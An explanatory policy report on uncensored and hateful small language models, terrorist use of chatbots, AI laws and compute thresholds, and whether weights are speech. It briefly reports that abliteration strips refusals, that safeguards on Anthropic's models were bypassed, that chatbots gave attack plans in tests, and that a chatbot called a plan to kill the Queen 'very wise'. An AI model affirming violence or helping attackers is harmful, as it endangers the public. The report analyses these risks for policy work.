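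The most common size, 8.1 billion parameters, is more than five times that of the largest GPT-2, but a model that size still fits on a good home computer. The counts provide almost no information about toxic models trained from scratch. 10a Labs looked for models whose makers had removed safety training, and a model pretrained on forum posts has none to remove. Someone could have put dozens of GPT-2-class hate models on Hugging Face without the census counting them.

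### What people build with them

10a Labs searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found 1,643 applications that run on uncensored models or recommend them. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. The company classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous.

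Few of these programs seem to be popular. Together they had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), an average of seven each. A published hacking tool shows what its maker intended, but not that it works or that anyone has used it on a victim.

Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, including an erotic chat service with a reported 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. They also report that people have used such models to produce sexual material involving children. This is the clearest harm in any of the hub studies, and it doesn't depend on whether the text persuades anyone.

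The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended an abliteration tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Neither story establishes that a crime followed.

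### Hall's assessment of the terrorist threat

Jonathan Hall, then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, considered in July 2025 how terrorists might use AI that generates text, images and sound. Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, divided the possible harms into seven categories:

| Category | Example | Hall's view |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda productivity | Translating a magazine, designing posters | Terrorists will most likely use standard tools |
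| Propaganda innovation | Deepfakes of dead attackers, racist games | Take-up may vary; purpose-built tools are unlikely |
| Chatbot radicalisation | A chatbot that encourages a lonely person towards violence | The hardest problem for the law |
| Attack facilitation | Advice on targets or avoiding surveillance | Gains may be incremental |
| Attack innovation | Help with biological or chemical agents | Needs prior expertise |
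| Moderation evasion | Altering known propaganda so that filters miss it | A present danger, but other sites are unmoderated anyway |
| Social degradation | Disinformation that turns groups against each other | May have the greatest eventual effect |

Hall thought it "far more likely" that propagandists would use powerful general models than build their own. He had tried some ready-made terrorist chatbots, which their makers presented as satire, and found that they would promote terrorism. But he noted that a chatbot's answers depend overwhelmingly on the questions. For example, a chatbot imitating Osama bin Laden will also give a recipe for lemon sponge if asked. He knew of no chatbot designed to radicalise people.

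Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'* attributes the phrase in its title to Hall. In his report, Hall uses it to describe an argument he expects others to make, that Parliament shouldn't change the law for "purely theoretical use cases". He called this argument plausible, but pointed out that the law had been slow to react when the internet changed terrorism. He did call more persuasive propaganda a "theoretical possibility" himself, and didn't consider it a reason to widen terrorism law. The headline therefore exaggerates his confidence, but he had little evidence, and could find only one case anywhere in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed the planning of an attack.

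### What terrorists have used since

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 public cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence. According to its press release, reprinted by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), the cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. One case is the November 2025 explosion in New Delhi. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT beforehand to research bomb-making.

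The most detailed evidence comes from Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram and its offshoot, Islamic State West Africa Province. According to ADF Magazine, they described using tools including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek to plan attacks and design explosives. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both factions had set up dedicated AI units. The advice didn't always help. Fighters who used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film lost eighteen men in training, while eight made the jump.

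These interviews support Hall's prediction. Boko Haram had money, staff and a strong interest in AI, and its former members described using products that anyone can open in a browser. Hall suggested that fear of surveillance might keep terrorists away from online chatbots until offline models were readily available. Thousands of uncensored offline models were available by 2025, yet many plotters kept using online chatbots.

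One reason may be that ordinary chatbots are helpful enough. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a US Government Accountability Office test in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for attacks. In Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, about a third of the responses from 27 leading models would have given an attacker usable help. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports a larger test in October, which 60% of more than 130 AI systems failed.

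In the test of 27 models, open models without safety training complied with almost every request. An attacker whom other models keep refusing could therefore benefit from switching to one of these. A GPT-2-class model would also comply, but its advice would be worthless.

None of this shows how many attacks would have failed without AI. A plotter who asked a chatbot about explosives might have found the same answer with a search engine. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier but not to transform terrorism overnight. This is close to Hall's view a year earlier, although the list of cases has grown since then.

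### Persuasion, harassment and radicalisation

There is very little evidence that text from a small model has persuaded or hurt anyone. The Cornell surveys of GPT-2 measured whether readers found its news stories credible, not whether the stories changed their minds. Nobody measured how posts by GPT-4chan's bots affected the people who read them.

The one case Hall found involved a chatbot that its user had trained as a virtual girlfriend. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow into the grounds of Windsor Castle, intending to kill the Queen. He had told the chatbot his plan, and it had called the idea "very wise". A court later sentenced him to nine years in prison for treason. Chail had poor mental health and might have acted even without the chatbot's approval.

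The conversation took place almost a year before ChatGPT came out, with technology much weaker than today's free chatbots. Agreeing with somebody takes a few words and no knowledge of the world. A small model trained on conversations could do that, so its poor longer answers may do little to protect a person who mainly wants encouragement. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that he worried more about abliterated models egging people on than about the information they provide.

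The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online, has tested 11 chatbots for the risk that they could push someone toward violence. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes this as a risk that "almost nobody else is measuring".

No one seems to have asked readers to compare a small toxic model's writing with a free chatbot's. The chatbot would almost certainly do better on anything longer than a few sentences, because it can stay on a subject and adapt an argument to a particular reader. For one-line insults, the difference in quality could be negligible, and it might matter more that the small model doesn't refuse to write them.

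### Harm that would go unrecorded

Incident databases rely heavily on press reports. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classifies the events as actual harm because a news article linked AI use to deaths and damage. It describes the AI's role as "pivotal", but the only reason it gives is that the AI provided information that facilitated the attacks. Several trackers may count the same widely reported case, so adding their totals would be a mistake.

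The use of ordinary chatbots is easier to discover than the use of a model on a laptop. Chatbot companies can keep records of conversations, which investigators can request. A model on a laptop sends nothing to its developer, so the police would have to seize the laptop and recognise what was on it. Some of the apparent preference for ChatGPT may therefore reflect where investigators can look. The Boko Haram interviews are a useful check because they didn't depend on company records and still pointed to commercial chatbots. But they cover one region, and people may forget or conceal things when they describe their time in a terrorist group.

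The lack of documented attacks involving a purpose-built model is fairly good evidence that such models aren't yet important to organised terrorism, but weak evidence about what one person might do next year. Training a model to match the largest GPT-2 for under $50 became possible only in March 2026, and court cases and research interviews usually follow events by months or years.

The absence of recorded harassment cases is weak evidence that none occurred. Terrorism researchers don't set out to collect ordinary online abuse, and victims can't tell whether a model wrote a message or which model it was. GPT-4chan's posts are on record because Kilcher publicised them. Someone who ran the same bots and kept quiet would probably not appear in any of these databases.

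## What the law covers: size, capability and purpose

Someone who trains a GPT-2-class model on forum posts and publishes the weights will probably fall outside every law written for advanced AI. Those laws apply only above a certain level of training compute or ability, and a $40 model falls far short of both. A few newer laws apply based on a program's purpose, whatever its size, but legislators have so far used them against sexual images and not hateful text. General laws on threats, harassment and stirring up hatred still apply to anyone who posts what the model writes.

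### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines by the range of tasks they can do. That range is hard to measure, so in July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with an indicative threshold for training compute. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model above the threshold may still fall outside the definition if it can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech. Because the threshold is guidance, the Commission can change it without new legislation.

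Karpathy's $73 run is a useful test case. It lasted 3.04 hours on eight H100s, or about 87,600 chip-seconds, and an H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers:

87,600 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8.7 × 10¹⁹ operations

No chip works at its maximum speed throughout a run, so the true figure is lower. The 6 × N × D formula gives about 3.8 × 10¹⁹. Even the upper limit is less than a thousandth of the EU figure and less than a millionth of 10²⁶, the threshold in California and New York.

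| Training run | Operations | Times below 10²³ | Times below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 200,000 | 200 million |
| Thomas's 163-million-parameter model, trained at home | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 33,000 | 33 million |
| nanochat, 3.04 hours | at most 9 × 10¹⁹ | 1,100 | 1.1 million |
| Li and colleagues' model with 25% 4chan text | about 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 670 | 670,000 |
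| TypewriterLM | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 16 | 16,000 |
| talkie | 2.0 × 10²² | 5 | 5,000 |
| Tice and colleagues' model trained on misbehaving AIs | 2.3 × 10²² | 4 | 4,400 |

At $3 per chip-hour and the chip speed used in the earlier estimates, 10²³ operations would cost about $420,000 and 10²⁶ about $420 million. A well-funded university group could therefore afford to reach the EU figure, but only large companies and governments could afford to come close to the American one.

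talkie is below the EU figure by a factor of only five. Its makers said they hoped to follow it with a historical model at the level of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations to train. If the new model needed as much computing as GPT-3 did, it would cross the EU threshold.

A provider of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training text. Crossing the threshold would therefore not oblige the makers to do anything about racism in the output. Providers who release their weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The summary could still help a model hub that wanted to limit the share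 of hateful text in training data.

Under a separate test in the guidelines, people who modify someone else's model become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If they can't find out how much that was, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that limit is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, or $140,000 of computing. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 6,000 abusive examples takes about 1/68,000 of that. Even fine-tuning it on all 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan posts in Li and colleagues' experiment would take only about 1/37.

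The one-third rule measures the training compute used to modify a model, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. For example, abliteration removes most refusals with almost no training compute. The rule sensibly avoids burdening every small company that adapts a model to its own business, but it also leaves out nearly everyone who makes an uncensored model.

### State laws for the largest developers

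California's law, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are foundation models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a "broad data set", designed for generality, and adaptable to many different tasks.

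A model trained only on one message board would probably fail the first of those tests, whatever its size. This is unlikely to matter in practice, because 4chan alone doesn't have enough posts to train a 10²⁶-operation model. But if the compute threshold were lowered, California's law would probably still exclude such a model because its training data is too narrow. A mixture of forum posts and ordinary web text, like the one Li and colleagues used, would probably count as broad.

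The law also defines harm narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The list does not include racist abuse or propaganda. The law also makes an exception for information already available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, which is close to the marginal-risk test.

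Developers covered by the law must disclose certain information, but they don't need permission to release a model. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Open-weight models are not exempt, because the law defines deployment to include making a model available for "use, modification, copying".

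The 10²⁶-operation threshold applies to the total computing used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a company can't avoid the threshold by dividing one large run into stages. If a hobbyist downloads an open model above the threshold and removes its refusals for a few dollars, the result is still a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing, so on a plain reading the hobbyist has no duties.

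New York took the same approach after some negotiation. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that its obligations were broad and not specific enough. The amended text from the New York State Senate repeats California's definition of a foundation model and its 10²⁶ threshold. The amendments also added the $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 New York companies are still preparing for them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that people who only use or build on others' models are not frontier developers in New York either. Illinois has since passed a similar law covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's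 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's legislators knowingly left smaller models out to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In the same findings, they wrote that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks that would require further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. Its recommendations must keep "frontier model" aimed at the frontier of AI development. As the largest training runs grow, that probably means a higher threshold, regardless of what small models cost to train.

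Congress could override the state laws before they have much effect. A bipartisan House draft from June would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The power to block releases would go much further than anything in the state laws, and how far it applied to small models would depend on the definition of "unsafe".

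### Export controls

The US government has twice tried to control AI models through export law. The first attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, again with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models whose weights were public. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to restricting access to a factory while its blueprints are online, and concludes that nobody has found a workable way to close the gap. The rule had little effect because the Trump administration decided not to enforce it.

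The second attempt applied only to Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) links the letter to reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

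Commerce relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on its power to require a licence when an item might end up with a hostile country's military intelligence service. It had never used either power in this way before. Mayer Brown points out that the government had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The government had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued.

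The control lasted 18 days. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted selected partners for Mythos 5, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted all the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The courts will therefore probably not decide whether the letter was lawful.

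The letter contained no compute threshold, so in principle Commerce could send a similar one about a much smaller model if it could connect that model to national security or foreign military intelligence. That connection would be hard to make for a model that writes like 4chan. The letter also worked only because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers and could turn them off. US export rules generally exclude software and technology that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but thinks export controls can still help if applied at the right chokepoints. It is hard to think of a chokepoint for a GPT-2-class model, which can be trained on eight rented chips in less than two hours.

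### Federal testing of the most capable models

In early June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a system for the government to test advanced models before release. The order covers models based on their capability instead of the compute used to train them. The National Security Agency and two other agencies write a classified benchmark, and a model that scores high enough on it becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government up to 30 days of early access. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order* notes that the scheme is voluntary and that the order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing.

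The order reflects a shift in the government's concerns that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes. The focus has moved from AI safety, such as whether a model's behaviour matches human values, towards security against external threats such as cyberattacks. A model's tendency to produce racist text might have been relevant under the older approach but has no obvious place in the newer one.

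Administration officials explained the testing framework to AI companies on 4 August. It covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report. Open-weights models from American companies are exempt, and the limit to closed American models appears to exclude Chinese open models such as Qwen too. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The next day, *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told the industry they were considering adding open models.

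It is unclear whether they have done so, because the government did not publish the framework when it was finished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the text was still secret. It remained secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers as an unanswered question. The best available account of American policy on open weights is therefore a set of press reports from August. Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's national security technology strategy, also from August, never mentions open weights in its 24 pages.

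A good capability test would detect a dangerous hacking model even if a cheaper training method had produced it for $10,000, whereas a compute threshold would miss it. But somebody has to submit the model for testing, and a test detects only the ability it was written to measure. A GPT-2-class model can't write a working exploit, so it would score close to zero on a hacking test however abusive its prose was.

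### The British offence and the European ban

Legislators can instead prohibit programs by purpose. The UK Parliament did this for programs that make images of child sexual abuse. It was already illegal in Britain to create, possess or share such images, including those generated with AI, but the models used to make them were not illegal. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes offenders who take an ordinary image model, fine-tune it on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, came across a web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

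Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it is a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing for producing child sexual abuse images or helping to produce them. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, which is broad enough to cover a file of model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 create similar offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland.

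The wording covers both pretraining a harmful model from scratch ("make") and fine-tuning an existing one ("adapt"), with no minimum size, compute or price. Keeping a copy would also be a crime, even after a model hub had taken the model down, so the police could charge people they found with one.

People accused of possessing or supplying a model have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A person who received a model without asking for it and got rid of it within a reasonable time also has a defence to a possession charge. Neither defence applies to the person who made the model. Other defences cover work to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and the work of the intelligence agencies and the online regulator Ofcom. The Act also lets ministers authorise other organisations to hold these models for testing.

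An internet company that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly once it found out. A model hub such as Hugging Face would therefore not have to inspect every upload, but after a warning about such a model it could not leave the weights up while it considered what to do, as Hugging Face first did after complaints about GPT-4chan. Managers who consent to an offence by their company are also personally liable.

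The Home Office says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act contains no exemption for them, so this assurance depends on the words "made or adapted for use for". A general image model may be capable of producing abuse images, but its developer didn't make it for that. This distinction should protect ordinary companies. It would give weaker protection to a developer who knew that most users of a model wanted it for abuse and kept improving it.

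Section 72 did not come into force when the Act became law. On 25 August 2026 the government's legislation website still listed it as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). Legislators added the ban to the AI Act through an amendment that came into force in July. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It applies to what a system produces, so a small program on a home computer is not exempt because of its size. Like the British offence, it does not cover hateful text.

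### Why hateful text is harder to define

Jonathan Hall, the British terrorism-law reviewer, has suggested extending this approach to text by making it an offence to create a program designed to stir up hatred. Such a law would be the first described here to cover a forum model because of the text it generates, but it would be much harder to draft and enforce than section 72.

Section 72 can be short because other laws already define which images are illegal. With few exceptions, possessing an indecent photograph of a child is a crime whatever the owner intended and whether or not anybody else sees it, so Parliament only had to prohibit tools for making more of them. The legality of hateful text depends on intent and context, so a sentence that is criminal in a leaflet can be lawful in a history book. Under the Public Order Act 1986, racist words are criminal if they are threatening, abusive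 or insulting and the speaker either intends to stir up racial hatred or is likely to do so in the circumstances. For hatred based on religion or sexual orientation, the words must be threatening and the speaker must intend to stir up hatred.

When a developer finishes training a language model, there is no distributed text or audience to consider, so a court would have to decide whether text that nobody has yet generated would be criminal in circumstances that don't yet exist. By contrast, investigators can run an image generator and look at the pictures.

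The training data is also better evidence of intent in image cases than in text cases. Someone who fine-tunes a model on abuse imagery has committed a crime by possessing the imagery, and has hardly any innocent reason to use it. Posts from 4chan are public, so having them is no evidence of what a person meant to do.

The remaining criterion is the maker's purpose, but people have made nearly identical models for very different purposes. The Middlebury researchers were studying a threat, Li and colleagues were looking for ways to make models less toxic, and Kilcher called his bots a prank. A recruiter for a violent movement could use any of these models, and no one can tell from a model's weights why somebody trained it.

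Section 72's defence for preventing or detecting crime would be too narrow for this range of work. It might protect the Middlebury team, but Li and colleagues were studying model training, and the makers of talkie were studying the past. A law on hateful text would need a defence for research, and probably others for journalism, art and satire. Each would be easy to claim, and the makers of the terrorist chatbots that Hall tried out had already claimed satire.

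Purpose can sometimes be proved, because many people announce what they are doing. 10a Labs could class a quarter of the applications it found as explicitly malicious from what their makers had published, which is the sort of evidence a prosecutor would use. Messages to customers, instructions for posting automatically and a list of targets would also help. But the other three quarters were ambiguous, and a new offence would lead careless makers to word their descriptions more carefully. The offence would work best against people who sell or promote a hate model to others, and least well against someone who trains one at home and says nothing, who is also the hardest to find.

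Existing law may be enough for that person. Somebody who posts thousands of threatening messages can be guilty of an offence whether they typed or generated them. Hall's proposal would also make it possible to intervene before anyone has posted anything. Whether that is worth the risk to researchers depends on how much harm these models do, and there is very little evidence of that so far.

### Whether weights are speech

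In the United States, the First Amendment limits how legislators can regulate these models. If publishing model weights is speech, a law that requires a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, which courts almost always reject. American courts have protected source code as speech since the 1990s, when a cryptographer challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. They have not settled whether the same protection extends to weights.

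Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment does not generally protect publishing weights. Programmers read each other's source code and learn from it, but weights are mainly instructions for a machine, and nobody can find an argument by reading a file of 1.5 billion numbers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, similarly conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They believe the government could license dangerous models, much as it certifies aircraft, approves drugs in stages and regulates nuclear plants, if it wrote the rules to withstand a challenge in court.

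But a music file is also a list of numbers that means nothing without a machine, and it is clearly protected, so being unreadable can't be the whole test. One essay in Lawfare, an American website on law and security, argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a strong claim to be "pure speech", the category with the most protection. Its author concedes that this claim is contestable and doesn't think accepting it would put AI beyond regulation. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a paper from a group that campaigns against technology regulation, relies on the public's right to receive information and developers' right to editorial control.

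The best reply to the music comparison is that a recording carries something a person chose to express, while a chatbot can produce sentences its developers never thought of and would reject. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, makes this point about general models, arguing that their outputs are not really messages from one human to another. It does not claim that weights have no First Amendment protection. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines the same boundary between the functional and the expressive.

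That reply is weaker for models trained on a narrow corpus. Someone who trains a model only on the writings of one movement has picked a message, much as the editor of an anthology does, while a company that trains on most of the web has not. The narrowly trained model will also mostly produce what its trainer intended. Kilcher could say that GPT-4chan was a comment on 4chan, or on how researchers test for truthfulness. The case for treating a model as speech may therefore be stronger for the small models that a law on hate would target than for the large ones that existing laws cover.

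American courts are also much stricter with laws that single out speech for its content or viewpoint than with laws that apply whatever the message. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies regardless of what a model writes, and a benchmark for hacking measures what it can do to a computer, but Hall's offence would depend directly on the ideas in the output. The First Amendment has no general exception for hate speech, so an American version of the offence would punish people for making a tool to produce mostly lawful text. Courts would probably strike it down even if they decided that weights themselves were not speech.

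In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections from the start, without waiting for the courts. The protections would reduce the government's speed and discretion somewhat, even if they turned out not to be required, but they would give the system a better chance of surviving if a court later ruled that weights were speech.

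The Supreme Court set out the classic protections against film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, the censor must go to court and prove that it is unlawful, and the court must rule promptly. A regulator could plausibly meet a similar standard for a model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws, by demonstrating an attack to a judge. For a $40 model that writes racist posts, the regulator would have to prove that the posts were illegal, and most such posts are legal in the United States.

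## Whether release controls can keep pace with falling costs

A rule against releasing a model stops only people who can't train an equivalent themselves, and that group shrinks as training gets cheaper. Anyone with $50, some programming skill and a forum's archive can already train a toxic model of about GPT-2's size. Very few people can yet afford to train the most capable models, but the cost of matching any one of them is falling too.

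### How long a price barrier lasts

Suppose a training run costs C₀ today and its price falls by a factor of g every year. Someone with a budget of B can afford it after

t = ln(C₀ / B) / ln(g) years

The cost of training a model to match the largest GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. At that rate, a $1 million run would cost $100 after about 10 years. If the cost fell 1.65-fold a year, roughly the gain from better training methods alone, the same drop would take about 18 years.

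Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite prices of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. The formula gives these waiting times, where the shorter time assumes 2.5-fold a year and the longer one 1.65-fold:

| Training run | Starting price | Years until it costs $10,000 | Years until it costs $100 |
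|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | $1 million | 5–9 | 10–18 |
| GPT-3, from 2020 | $4.6 million | 7–12 | 12–21 |
| GPT-4, from 2023 | $100 million | 10–18 | 15–28 |
| 10²⁶ operations, from 2026 | $420 million | 12–21 | 17–30 |

Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the price, large differences in price make fairly small differences in time. GPT-4 cost over twenty times as much as GPT-3, but this adds only three to six years to the wait. A group with $10,000 can afford the same model five to nine years before a hobbyist with $100, so a barrier that still stops hobbyists may have stopped working against organised groups years earlier.

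The formula predicts exact dates poorly. By July 2024, when Karpathy matched GPT-2 for $672, the price had been falling about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the price would have reached $73 in the spring of 2027, but Karpathy managed a $73 run in January 2026. The rate also varies between models. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. At that rate, the price of the $1 million run would fall to $100 in seven years.

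The formula also assumes that outsiders can copy the methods that make training cheaper. They could with GPT-2, since hobbyists published their code and OpenAI had described the network in 2019. OpenAI revealed almost no such details about GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think that the best methods now spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers, and other groups finding the same ideas. They add that large training runs are difficult to engineer, so money alone doesn't produce a good model. Both points suggest that the most capable models will stay out of reach for longer than the table implies. Scarce data would have the same effect, because cheaper chips don't lower the price of expert text.

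The biggest error in the other direction is assuming that people have to train the model themselves. Once any developer publishes the weights, everyone else has to pay only for the download and a machine to run the model on. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's output, is another shortcut. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones.

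### Access and performance

Falling costs help the richest developers as well as the poorest. Pilz and colleagues describe this with two functions. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, and those operations produce a model with performance

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. When either rises, a given level of performance costs less (the *access effect*) and a given amount of money buys more performance (the *performance effect*). Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe drew the same distinction for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

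Pilz and colleagues consider three kinds of developer: a very large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual. The large investor reaches a new ability first, the company later and the individual last. By then, the large investor has moved well ahead. If the worst dangers come from the newest abilities, governments can deal with them for a time by supervising a few large companies.

Leading developers lose their advantage when useful performance has a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so later advances hardly mattered and smaller developers caught up. Short abusive posts probably have a low ceiling too. A model that costs a million times as much can write a far better essay, but its one-line insults may be no more hurtful. If so, falling costs let an individual reach most of the useful performance, and supervising the leading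 companies does not prevent this.

AI models' hacking ability has no apparent limit, so leading developers can use their best models to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. This doesn't work where attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not be enough to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

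They also note an exception to the rule that dangerous abilities first appear in the largest models. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. That much computing costs about $420 at late-2026 rental prices and the chip speed used in the earlier estimates. Specialised biological models could therefore be cheap to train and, unlike a GPT-2-class language model, seriously dangerous.

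### Buying time to adapt

If the price of a given AI capability keeps falling, controls on it can only delay its spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, concludes that governments should use the delay to prepare. She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards.

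Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also compares controlling AI to controlling nuclear weapons. Nuclear control has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It worked as well as it did because bombs need a scarce physical material, whereas training a GPT-2-class model takes only a few rented chips.

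Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can repair software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Toner supports short delays in open release because they lengthen the buffer. She also wants better forecasts of dangerous abilities so that these preparations can start earlier.

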